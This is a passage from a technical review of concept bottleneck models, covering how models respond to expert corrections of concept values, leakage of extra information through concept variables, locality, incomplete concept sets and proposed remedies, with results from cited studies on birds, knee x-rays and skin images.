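Training on true values does not guarantee a good response either. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model classifies completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. Each of its 27 concepts states that one row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. The label predictor was a logistic regression trained on true concept values, and it passed a board to a person whenever its prediction was too uncertain to meet a target of 99% accuracy. Even with all 27 values correct, its predictions were still too uncertain for about 42% of the boards it had passed to a person. It gave boards with two broken constraints an average probability of 0.89 of being valid. A logistic regression adds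 up weighted evidence, and here the 25 satisfied constraints outweighed the two broken ones. The weak response of the linear knee model may have a similar cause, though the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

### Training a model to respond to corrections

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, made the response to corrections part of the training objective. They define a model's intervenability as the average fall in loss that an edit produces:

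intervenability = E[L_Y(ŷ, y) − L_Y(ŷ′, y)]

Here ŷ is the answer before the edit and ŷ′ is the answer after it. The average is over cases and over a distribution of edits that the researcher chooses, such as correcting random sets of concepts, so the value depends on that choice. A positive value means edits help on average.

Their method also works on standard networks, which have no list of concepts to edit. The researchers first train a probe, a small model that predicts the concepts from the activations z at one layer. To make a correction, they search for new activations z′ that minimise

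w × L_C(probe(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′)

where c′ is the list of desired concept values and w is a weight. The search looks for activations that the probe reads as c′ and that lie close to the original ones. The rest of the network then runs on z′.

To tune a network, Laguna and colleagues minimise (1 − β) × L_Y(ŷ, y) + β × L_Y(ŷ′, y). In their experiments, they set β to 1 and train only the layers after the edit, which leaves the activations and the probe unchanged. This addresses the mismatch directly, because the later layers train on the edited activations they will receive.

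The researchers tried this on chest x-rays, where the answer is whether the radiologist's report records any finding and the concepts are 13 specific labels from the same report. Standard networks did not respond to corrections. After tuning, they gave better answers when corrected and outperformed concept bottleneck models. However, a correct list of findings largely determines whether there is any finding, so corrections can help a lot on this task. The comparison also included only joint concept bottleneck models, which had responded less well to corrections than independent ones in Koh and colleagues' experiments, although the training scheme made little difference on Laguna and colleagues' synthetic data.

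Tuning also changes what the curve shows. The flat curve before tuning suggests that the network did not rely much on these concepts, or at least not in the form the probe reads. The rising curve after tuning shows that the later layers have learned to use them, but it does not show how the original network reached its answers.

Tarek, Saber and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *TRACE*, a model that assesses how glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, responds to treatment. TRACE compares two brain scans, estimates the tumour's size in each, and sorts the patient's response into one of four classes. During training, the researchers replace each predicted measurement with the true one with a probability that rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over the first 15 passes through the data. The model computes its answer twice, once from the predicted measurements (ŷ) and once from the mixture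 of predicted and true ones (ỹ). The training loss includes a penalty of 0.5 × D(ŷ ‖ ỹ), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

This consistency training keeps the answer from changing abruptly when the model receives true values. But on its own, the penalty would be smallest for a label predictor that ignored corrections, since its answers with and without them would always agree. Other terms in the loss have to make the predictor use the measurements.

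Removing the penalty lowered the model's macro F1 score (an average over the four classes, with a maximum of 1) from 0.696 to 0.354. Tarek and colleagues ran this comparison on only one of five splits of the data, the one where the full model did best, and they measured the score without any corrections. The comparison is therefore evidence that the penalty improves ordinary predictions, but it doesn't show how much the penalty improves the response to corrections.

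They tested corrections on the full model separately. Without corrections, it scored 0.477 on average over the five splits. Correcting between one and eight concepts gave an average score of 0.576 when the most useful concepts came first and 0.392 when the order was random. In random order, the score dropped below its starting point after more than two corrections. The researchers attribute the drop to inconsistencies between related measurements. The 0.576 score is somewhat optimistic, because they ranked the concepts by their effect on the same patients they used to measure the score.

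### Which concepts to correct first

An expert's time is expensive, so a useful model needs few corrections. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the next concept. One picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Another picks the concept whose correction should change the answer most. For concept i with predicted probability ĉᵢ, it computes

(1 − ĉᵢ) × D(ŷ with cᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ × D(ŷ with cᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ)

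This score is the average change in the answer over the two values the expert might enter. A very uncertain concept can still score near zero if the label predictor hardly uses it.

Shin and colleagues found that halving the error on birds took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. The advantage was smaller when they corrected attributes in groups, where it took 7 of the 28 groups instead of 11. On the skin images, the rule based on the expected change did best, though by a smaller margin. This rule runs the label predictor about twice for every concept, which takes very little time compared with an expert's work. They also found that it helps to divide a fixed number of corrections across a batch of cases, with more going to the difficult ones. A curve drawn for random corrections may therefore understate what a user could achieve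 with a good rule for choosing what to correct.

Two common practices distort the bird curves. The first is using 0 for attributes that are not visible in a photograph, as Koh and colleagues describe doing in their appendix. But 0 means "absent", and a black tern whose wings are out of view still has black wings. Shin and colleagues isolated the effect by using only photographs for which the encoder had every concept right, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the error kept rising, to more than seven times its starting value.

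The second practice is majority voting. Because the annotations for single photographs are noisy, researchers give every bird of a species the values that most of its photographs have. Correcting all the concepts then lowers the error on birds to 0%, compared with about 29% on the skin images. The 0% is partly a result of the voting, because the "true" values now describe the species, and supplying them effectively gives the model the answer. For example, most black terns in the data have black underparts, but a few have white ones. The model tends to name those few correctly only if their underparts are entered as black. Someone who looks at the photograph and accurately enters white can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one.

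### Who makes the corrections

Real editors make mistakes, and Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect of those mistakes. Their models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, using seven concepts such as the shape of the head and whether the robot has knees. Because the researchers wrote the rule that determines the type, they know every true value. The corrections came from a source that was always right, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which received a sharper picture than the concept encoder did. With all three sources, the researchers corrected only robots for which a correction seemed likely enough to change the answer.

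The table gives the accuracy of a plain concept bottleneck model under two versions of the rule. In the balanced version, many body parts matter and the two types are equally common. In the sparse version, only three parts matter and most robots are Glorps.

| Rule | Always guessing the commoner type | No corrections | Perfect | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
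| Sparse | 87.5% | 83.9% | 97.3% | 90.6% | 87.5% |

The sparse version appears to show that all three sources help, but the language model's corrections only brought the model up to the level of calling every robot a Glorp. In the balanced version, which the researchers ran with ten random seeds rather than four, the language model's corrections made the answers slightly worse. That language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, and stronger current models may well do better.

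More corrections by a fallible editor can lower accuracy. In the balanced version, allowing the simulated expert one correction per robot raised accuracy to 88.6%, about the level of a standard network. Accuracy was 86.6% with up to three corrections and 86.0% with all seven. An editor who is right 80% of the time improves a concept value on average only if the encoder is right less often than that. The first correction usually goes where the encoder is weak, and later ones overwrite values that were mostly right already.

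The expert and the language model had about the same average accuracy on the concepts, roughly 80%, yet the expert's corrections were far more useful. The difference was due to knees, which needed correction most often because the encoder could detect them only at chance. The expert was right about knees 80% of the time and the language model 50%. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sets of answers for knees alone, the language model's corrections became more useful. With all concepts corrected, they gave an answer accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 84.0% for the expert's. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to an editor's usefulness when the editor's errors fall on the concepts that the encoder gets wrong.

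A developer can remove most of the benefit of corrections without noticing. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight on knees to be zero or positive, as a developer might if they believed that knees cannot count against a robot being a Glorp. The true weight is negative, so training set it to zero. Before corrections, the restricted model was more accurate than the unrestricted one because it no longer relied on a concept that the encoder could not detect. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model.

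Annotations by real people give some idea of what human editors could achieve. In the knee data, most of the concept values come from a single radiologist, while two readers graded each x-ray and a third settled some of their disagreements. Koh and colleagues take the drop in error after correction as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that showing this would take careful human studies. Skirzyński and colleagues used clinicians' annotations of seven concepts in images of skin lesions. Correcting all seven raised the accuracy of melanoma detection from 69.0% to 83.8%. For 25 bird species, they used the original annotations of each photograph without majority voting. Correcting all 312 attributes raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%, but correcting up to ten raised it by only about three points.

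These annotators worked without seeing a model's predictions. A clinician who sees a wrong value may accept it, or may spend time on concepts that make no difference, and we cannot tell from stored annotations how often either happens. Tarek and colleagues cite some evidence from clinicians who did correct a model's predictions. In work on breast ultrasound by Bunnell and colleagues, clinicians' corrections to the predicted concepts improved the final classification.

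## Leakage: information in a concept variable beyond the concept

When Shin and colleagues corrected concept values for skin images, the answers got worse. They suspected that the predicted values had held extra information about the answer. Information in a concept variable beyond what the concept's true value contains is called leakage. An edit overwrites the whole variable, so it erases the extra information along with the old concept value.

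### A correct confirmation that spoils the answer

Suppose a model scores the presence of a bone spur in a knee x-ray from 0 to 1, then uses the score to classify the disease as severe or not. The score is 0.1 when there is no spur, 0.6 when there is a spur and the disease is mild, and 0.9 when there is a spur and the disease is severe. The label predictor predicts "severe" when the score is above 0.8. If a score above 0.5 counts as "present", the model's spur and severity predictions are all correct.

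A doctor examines a mild case, sees the spur and confirms it, which changes the score from 0.6 to 1. The model now wrongly predicts severe disease, even though its original prediction about the spur and the doctor's confirmation were both correct. The label predictor had been using the gap between 0.6 and 0.9 to tell mild disease from severe, and the edit removed that information.

Writing in a different number would not help. With 0.6, the model would classify every confirmed case as mild, and with 0.9 it would classify every one as severe. A doctor who knows only that there is a spur cannot tell which number to use.

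### Measuring leakage

Mutual information, I(A; B), is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If A and B are independent, their mutual information is zero.

Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the value in the model and Y for the correct answer. A concept variable leaks information about the task if

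I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

and it leaks information about another concept j if

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The right-hand sides are usually above zero. A bone spur is evidence of arthritis and tends to occur with a narrowed joint space, so even a spur variable without leakage should carry some information about both, and only information beyond that amount counts as leakage.

Suppose that in the example, out of every four patients, two have no spur and no severe disease, one has a spur and mild disease, and one has a spur and severe disease. The uncertainty about severity is then 0.81 bits. Knowing whether a patient has a spur determines severity for the half without one and leaves even odds for the half with one, so 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain and I(C; Y) is 0.31 bits. The model's score determines severity for every patient, so I(Ĉ; Y) is 0.81 bits, and the variable leaks the difference of 0.5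 bits about the task.

Subtracting one quantity from the other can hide a leak. An encoder that often mispredicts spurs loses some of the information that the true spur value gives about the answer, and this loss can cancel out the leaked information. The conditional quantity I(Ĉᵢ; Y | Cᵢ) avoids this problem because it measures how much information the variable gives about the answer once the true concept value is known. In the example, it is also 0.5 bits.

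Leakage spoils an edit only if the label predictor uses the extra information. In an independent model, the label predictor trains on true concept values, which here are only 0 and 1, so it cannot learn that 0.6 means mild and 0.9 means severe. The concept score may still leak information, but the predicted label depends on that information much less.

### How researchers found it

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee x-rays with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck. They compared each model with an "oracle", a label predictor that received the true value of that concept. If the variable carried only information about its concept, the model could hardly do better than the oracle.

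The joint models' error on the grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, while the oracle's was between 0.59 and 0.80. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so one supposed concept value did almost as well as ten. The sequential and independent models had errors much closer to the oracle's. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that joint training tends to put information about the answer into the concept variables, and that independent training may be the only one of the three schemes that works as intended.

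Leakage also occurs when the encoder is trained without task labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used images of handwritten digits with all the fours and fives removed. The task was to say whether each digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so a label predictor that relied on their true values would be right 50% of the time. A label predictor trained on the probabilities from an already trained encoder was right 69% of the time.

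This happens because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. Different digits lie at different distances, so the probability roughly records where an image sits among all the others, even though training did not reward the encoder for recording this. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the score for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that this position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

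In another experiment, the task was to predict whether at least two of three independent random numbers were positive. The model had concepts for the signs of the first two numbers but none for the third. The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A model given only the true signs of the first two numbers can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because the third number decides the answer whenever the first two have different signs. A jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, where chance is 0.5.

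Information leaked between concepts even when the model had all three. The score for one number predicted the signs of the others with an AUC above 0.6, although the numbers were unrelated. In a further test on digits, training the variables to be uncorrelated did not solve the problem, because uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other.

These results also matter for interpreting a model. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a predicted "increase in tremors" can be a good predictor of Parkinson's disease even if tremors themselves are not strongly related to the disease in the data.

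### Locality: which part of the input the encoder uses

Later work examines which parts of the input a model uses to predict a concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) define a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features sufficient to determine the concept. For the colour of a bird's tail, this region is the tail. A model respects locality if changes outside the region do not change the concept's predicted value.

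A variable can fail either the leakage test or the locality test and still pass the other. If severe disease comes with larger spurs, an encoder that uses only the spur may give larger spurs higher scores, and its score then leaks severity while respecting locality. If every bird in a dataset has a tail the same colour as its head, an encoder could infer the tail colour from the head, which violates locality without leakage. Its value would contain the same information as the true tail colour as long as the data included no bird whose head and tail differ in colour.

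Margeloiu and colleagues had looked at locality with saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not pick out the leg. They cautioned that such maps may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. Raman and colleagues instead blacked out parts of the images. On the bird photographs, covering the relevant part of the bird changed a concept's predicted probability by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one picture, the model still predicted the tail colour with the tail covered, which they attributed to the model using the head and body. The gap was wider on photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. There, the average change was 0.144 for relevant parts and 0.095 for unrelated ones.

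Blacked-out patches are unusual inputs, so some of the effect of covering an unrelated part may come from the patch itself. It is harder to explain the small effect of covering the relevant part this way.

Correlated concepts are one cause. If tail colour almost always matches head colour, the encoder can do well in training without learning to tell them apart. Raman and colleagues found that concept predictions became steadier when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. But the models still failed on images built so that the shape at one position was independent of the shape at another. Although the encoders predicted every concept correctly, deliberately chosen changes outside the local region could move a prediction by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the deepest encoders, the figure was above 0.9. This is a worst-case test, because such changes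 can produce images unlike any real one.

Poor locality affects what the label predictor learns, even though a user can still enter the correct concept value. If the "tail colour" value came from the bird's head throughout training, a sequential or joint label predictor has learned how head colour relates to species. Someone who then enters the true tail colour of an unusual bird gives the predictor a value with a different meaning from the one it learned.

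### Minimal concept bottleneck models

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. Standard training rewards a variable zⱼ for predicting its concept cⱼ but does not penalise it for containing other information. The variable could even encode the entire x-ray and still meet the objective perfectly, as long as cⱼ could be predicted from it.

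To find out what the model would answer if concept j had the value α, one needs p(zⱼ | cⱼ = α), the distribution of the variable given the concept. Almudévar and colleagues point out that the standard model does not define this distribution. The input determines zⱼ, and the model has no path from the concept to the variable. Koh and colleagues used a percentile rule, which sets zⱼ by convention. One could instead estimate the distribution from data by collecting the scores of all cases with a spur, but this doesn't solve the problem if the variable leaks. In the bone-spur example, half of those scores are 0.6 and half are 0.9, and the two values lead to different answers.

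Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), which is the information that the variable carries about the input beyond the concept. When this is zero, two x-rays with the same spur value have the same distribution of zⱼ, whatever else differs between them. The quantity is hard to compute directly, so the researchers minimise an upper limit on it:

E[D(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ))]

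Here p(zⱼ | x) is the distribution that the encoder produces for an input x, q(zⱼ | cⱼ) is a distribution that depends only on the concept cⱼ, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no concept, q is a bell curve centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. The encoder outputs the centre of another bell curve of the same width, so the penalty reduces to the squared distance between the two centres. A weight γ sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to the losses on the concepts and the answer.

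Under this penalty, training would pull the scores for mild and severe cases with a spur towards the same point, 3. The encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its output. Without this noise, a label predictor could use even a tiny remaining gap between the mild and severe scores. An editor who wants to set "spur present" can now write in 3.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by training two classifiers to predict a property outside the concept list. One used only the true concepts, and the other also used the model's variables. The score is how much adding the variables reduces uncertainty about the property, as a share of the total uncertainty about it. The table compares a standard joint model with a minimal model at the highest γ.

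| Images | Leakage, standard | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with objects | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Rendered shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the robot-arm images and rendered shapes, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that describe other aspects of the scene and carry little information about shape. The standard model's near-perfect accuracy therefore came almost entirely from leakage. The standard model also retained properties irrelevant to the task, such as the viewing angle of the rendered shapes, which the minimal model dropped at every setting of γ.

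The results on photographs are much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed less than one percentage point of the measured leakage, and on birds the reduction was about as large as the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage is difficult on varied images. They argue that the lower task accuracy is not a flaw, because concept accuracy hardly changed and the models rely less on outside information. This explanation fits the results on robot-arm images and rendered shapes well, but on CIFAR-10 task accuracy fell by 3.3 points with almost no change in the leakage score.

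The score can also miss leakage. At the lowest γ, the minimal model on rendered shapes had a score of 2.5% but named every shape correctly, which is impossible from the concepts alone. The score covered the colours of the floor and walls, so the variables probably encoded the shape itself.

The researchers then corrected concepts on the three sets of photographs. Correcting many concepts sometimes raised the standard model's error. Minimal models with a low or medium γ improved the most when some concepts remained uncorrected. On the animal photographs, where all the models leaked little, the methods responded almost identically, which is consistent with leakage causing the differences elsewhere. However, the comparison does not isolate leakage, because the two kinds of model also used different rules for choosing the number to write in.

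### Binary values and other remedies

A simpler remedy is to round the scores to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives them. In the bone-spur model, 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1, so confirming the spur changes nothing. The model also can no longer tell mild from severe disease when there is a spur. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a test on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the answer. The model still reached high accuracy with graded scores, but its accuracy dropped to about 50% with binary values, as it should.

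Binary values can still leak information through the encoder's mistakes. Suppose the encoder scores a spur 0.4 in mild disease and 0.9 in severe disease. Rounding gives 0 and 1, so the binary value reveals the severity perfectly. A doctor who corrects the 0 in a mild case to 1 makes the model's answer wrong, just as before. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of meaningless binary concepts, made by dividing the space of images at random, captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

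In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of models with binary and graded concept values. Among jointly trained models, accuracy on birds was 65.0% with binary values and 70.8% with graded ones. Under independent training, binary values did slightly better on birds (64.4% against 63.9%), probably because the label predictor had never learned to use the grading. On animals, graded values were still 1.6 points better under independent training.

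Galliamov and colleagues propose a penalty on I(X; Ĉ), all the information that the predicted concepts carry about the input. Unlike the penalty in the minimal model, it also counts the information that belongs to the concept. Their objective separately rewards I(Ĉ; Y), the information that the predicted concepts carry about the answer, whether or not it comes from the concept. With the penalty, the jointly trained model with graded scores improved from 70.8% to 72.7% on birds.

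Leakage about the task raises accuracy, so the higher accuracy is not evidence that there is less of it. The researchers also report a fall from 4.7 to 2.0 on a score that checks whether the concept variables are more closely related to one another than the true concepts are. This is evidence of less leakage between concepts. But by their own estimates, plain concept bottleneck models carried less information about the input than the penalised versions, the opposite of what the penalty should achieve. They suggest that the plain models had discarded useful information too. They also describe accuracy as rising steadily when they corrected concepts in the penalised models. But average accuracy over the corrections on birds was about 65%, below the 72.7% they report without corrections, which is hard to reconcile with a steady rise.

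Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, work on the layers before the concepts. They sort one layer's filters (units in an image network that each respond to a particular visual pattern) into 16 groups and compute two scores. Coherence is high if the filters in a group all correlate most strongly with the same concept, and coverage is high if most of the filters relevant to a concept are in one group. The model's "integrity" is the square root of the product of the two scores. During training, they reward similar behavior among filters in the same group and different behavior between groups.

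This raised integrity on birds from 0.50 to 0.62. It also made the models depend less on the background. When the researchers masked the background of animal photographs, task accuracy fell by 29% of its original value, compared with 40% for a standard model. Corrections helped about as much as in a standard model. Each figure comes from a single training run. Huang and colleagues say their results should not be taken as a direct measurement of leakage.

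The table shows how task accuracy changed from a jointly trained model with graded scores to the same kind of model with each remedy.

| Remedy | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Binary values (Galliamov and colleagues) | 70.8% → 65.0% | 87.6% → 85.3% |
| Strongest penalty on I(Z; X \| C) (Almudévar and colleagues) | 77.6% → 73.5% | 91.1% → 88.7% |
| Penalty on I(X; Ĉ) (Galliamov and colleagues) | 70.8% → 72.7% | 87.6% → 87.8% |
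| Filter grouping (Huang and colleagues) | 65.3% → 68.7% | 75.4% → 75.9% |

The starting points differ because the researchers used different networks and concept lists, so only the changes within a row are informative. The gains in the lower two rows are small compared with the differences between starting points.

Accuracy fell with the two remedies that directly restrict what the label predictor can learn from a concept variable beyond the concept, and it rose with the other two. On these datasets, the leaked information was partly making up for listed concepts that don't fully determine the answer or that the encoder predicts imperfectly. Some of the leakage may be harmless, as Espinosa Zarlenga argues, but when a model depends on it, a user who confirms a concept can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

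## Incomplete concept sets and routes around the concepts

Removing leakage tends to cost accuracy when the concept list leaves out something that the answer depends on. A concept set is complete if the input adds no information about the answer for someone who already knows the true concept values:

I(Y; X | C) = 0

Suppose a model has to tell lizards from cats, its photographs are split evenly between the two, and its listed concepts are "four legs" and "tail". Every animal in the photographs has both, so the concept values C leave one bit of uncertainty about the label Y. The photograph X determines the label, so I(Y; X | C) is 1 bit. A label predictor that receives only the true concept values can do no better than guess. Adding "scales" makes the concept set complete.

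Espinosa Zarlenga, who uses scales and reptiles as an example, argues that concept lists are usually incomplete because expert labels are expensive and designers cannot foresee every concept a later task will need. Some designers generate the lists automatically with language and image models, but models built on these lists still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. He infers that the images contain information the lists miss, though errors in the automatic labels could also explain part of the gap.

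The 112 bird attributes in common use are complete only because majority voting gives each species its own profile. Verghese and colleagues instead used the annotations of individual photographs. They chose 80 sets of 50 attributes and trained a linear classifier on each set to predict the species from the attributes' true values. Depending on the set, between 60% and 86% of the uncertainty about the species remained. A better classifier might have extracted more information from the same attributes.

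### Side channels and concept embeddings

Designers often compensate for an incomplete concept set by giving the label predictor another source of information. In a hybrid concept bottleneck model, the predictor receives extra activations ψ(x) alongside the concept values ĉ, so the prediction is ŷ = f(ĉ, ψ(x)). No concept labels constrain these activations, which form a side channel that bypasses the named concepts.

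A concept embedding model puts the extra information inside the concept variables. It represents each concept by a vector of, say, 16 numbers. From the input it computes one vector for "present", cᵢ⁺(x), and one for "absent", cᵢ⁻(x), and mixes them according to the predicted probability p̂ᵢ:

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ × cᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − p̂ᵢ) × cᵢ⁻(x)

An edit sets p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Both vectors depend on the photograph, so the selected one still carries information about it. In the lizard example, the vector for "tail present" could differ between scaly and furry tails, and confirming that the tail is present would not remove that difference.

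Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured the gains from these designs in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. The table gives accuracy without any edits, first with all the concepts and then with a random selection of them.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
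| Joint concept bottleneck | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept embedding | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

The plain bottleneck loses 11 to 15 percentage points when the list shrinks, while the models with another route lose little or nothing.

That route can also weaken or cancel an edit. Suppose the correct arthritis grade equals the bone-spur value, and a side channel z carries a copy of the encoder's spur estimate ĉ. The label predictor computes a × ĉ + (1 − a) × z. During ordinary training ĉ and z are always equal, so every value of a gives the same predictions and training doesn't favour any of them. Now suppose the encoder mistakes an artefact for a spur and scores it 2. A radiologist corrects ĉ to 0, but z is still 2. The new grade is 0 if a = 1 and 1 if a = 0.5. If a = 0, the correction has no effect.

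Espinosa Zarlenga found models that behave this way. On the list of 22 bird concepts, correcting concepts did not improve the accuracy of a hybrid model with a large side channel or a concept embedding model trained without edits. On the full list of 112, corrections improved all the leaky models, but less than they improved an independent model, and the concept embedding model trained without edits barely improved.

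### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if the concept list lacks something the answer depends on, an accurate model must get that information from the input by some other route. He also assumes, citing user studies, that users will not give up much accuracy for a model that is easier to interpret. He concludes that a practical model needs some leakage, and asks what kind leaves edits effective.

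He divides each concept variable into a part C̄ᵢ that an edit overwrites and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves alone. R stands for all the remainders together, including any side channel. Leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the remainder to supply what the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

In the lizard example, R has to carry the missing bit about scales. Localization requires that the information about a concept be in the part an edit overwrites:

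I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means all the concepts except i. The left side measures how much the overwritten part adds about the answer given the rest of the bottleneck, and the right side measures how much the true concept adds given the other concepts. The knee model with the copied spur value fails this condition because ĉ adds nothing once z is known. The left side is therefore zero, even though the true spur value determines the grade.

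To obtain sufficiency, he adds a term to the training loss, which is the error in the answer after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after the edits. The proof that this works starts with the label predictor, which receives the true concepts C and the remainder R after the edits. The lowest loss a flexible enough predictor can reach is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about the answer given C and R. This equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training cannot change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data, so lowering the loss means raising I(Y; R | C), up to its limit of I(Y; X | C). The proof assumes that an edit leaves R intact, so it does not cover cases where a concept variable is a single number and editing it erases the leaked information.

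He has no such proof for localization. He hypothesizes that networks tend to learn the simplest solution that fits, and that reading a concept from the place where the edits write it is simpler than encoding it a second time elsewhere. The knee example suggests that the new loss can also directly favour localization. If the encoder makes some mistakes on the training x-rays, only a = 1 gives the right grade after every correction. If it makes none, the loss is the same for every a, and the tendency to learn simple solutions is the only remaining reason to expect a = 1.

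Several older methods are closely related to this loss. Independent training, in which the label predictor receives only true concept values, is the limit as the weight on L_int grows. Concept embedding models normally train with random edits, which replace each concept's predicted probability with its true value with a probability of 0.25. Espinosa Zarlenga treats this as a special case that approximates L_int on average. The approximation is loose because random edits train the model mostly on partly corrected lists, which L_int leaves out. With 22 concepts, each replaced independently, a training example has about five or six corrected concepts and practically never all 22.

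### Results with 22 bird concepts

The main experiment uses 22 concepts from 7 of the 28 groups of bird attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a hybrid model with 500 unconstrained activations beside the 22 concept values and gave L_int a weight of 5. Before any edits, it named the species correctly for 73.3% of the photographs, compared with 47.6% for an independent model. It predicted the concepts about equally well, with a mean ROC-AUC (the AUC above, where chance is 50%) of 93.7% against 93.9%. It also responded to corrections, and after several of them it was more accurate than the independent model was with every concept correct, so information from outside the 22 concepts was still contributing.

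He then compared which inputs the two label predictors weight most heavily. Both are linear, so each species has one weight per input. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for a species fell on the same concepts in both models. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. A hybrid model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

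Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary network and assigned one concept to each. He didn't penalise the network for mispredicting concepts, but he included L_int, so part of the training consisted of writing the true concept values into those neurons and scoring the network's answer. After training, correcting the neurons made the network more accurate. Their unedited values also tracked the assigned concepts, with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.8%. He reports the same trends on four other sets of images and concepts. However, on the animal images with nine concepts, models whose edits erase the leaked information at first lost accuracy as he corrected their concepts, even with L_int.

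### What training on edits builds in

These results support the practical claim that a model can leak a great deal and still respond to corrections. They are weaker evidence about what the variables represent. The ordinary network had no concept loss, but it still received concept labels through the edits. Training taught the later weights to treat neuron 7 as a signal for, say, a hooked bill. The rest of the network could then lower its error by giving neuron 7 a high value for birds with hooked bills. The edits work because the network adapted to them during training, much as people adapt to a policy rule, so their success does not show that the network had a variable for hooked bills beforehand.

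In this version of the bird data, all photographs of a species have the same concept values, so any yes-or-no label that divides the species could serve as a concept. Suppose one neuron's concept were whether the species' name has an even number of letters. The true value rules out many species, so the label predictor would learn to use it, and setting the neuron to the true value would raise accuracy. The neuron's unedited value would also come to track the concept, since a network that can recognise species has all the information it needs. Yet the network would have had no variable for spelling before this training, and nothing like spelling is visible in the photographs.

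This matters to a researcher who wants to know how the original network worked, as it does with the networks that Laguna and colleagues tuned, but not to a radiologist who only wants to correct the model.

The comparison of weights needs similar caution, because L_int trains the hybrid model's concept weights on true values, as independent training does, so some similarity is expected. An input's influence depends on its size as well as its weight, and the 500 extra activations can take any size. Together they could affect the output more than the five most heavily weighted concepts. The extra activations must account for much of the 26-point difference in accuracy, because the two models predict the concepts equally well.

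Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such worries that when the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage only partly explains its predictions. This is true of the bird, whose 22 attributes do not fully explain why it belongs to its species. But the independent model computes its prediction from only the 22 displayed scores, so a user can retrace it exactly, whether or not it is correct. Retracing the hybrid model's prediction also requires interpreting 500 unnamed numbers.

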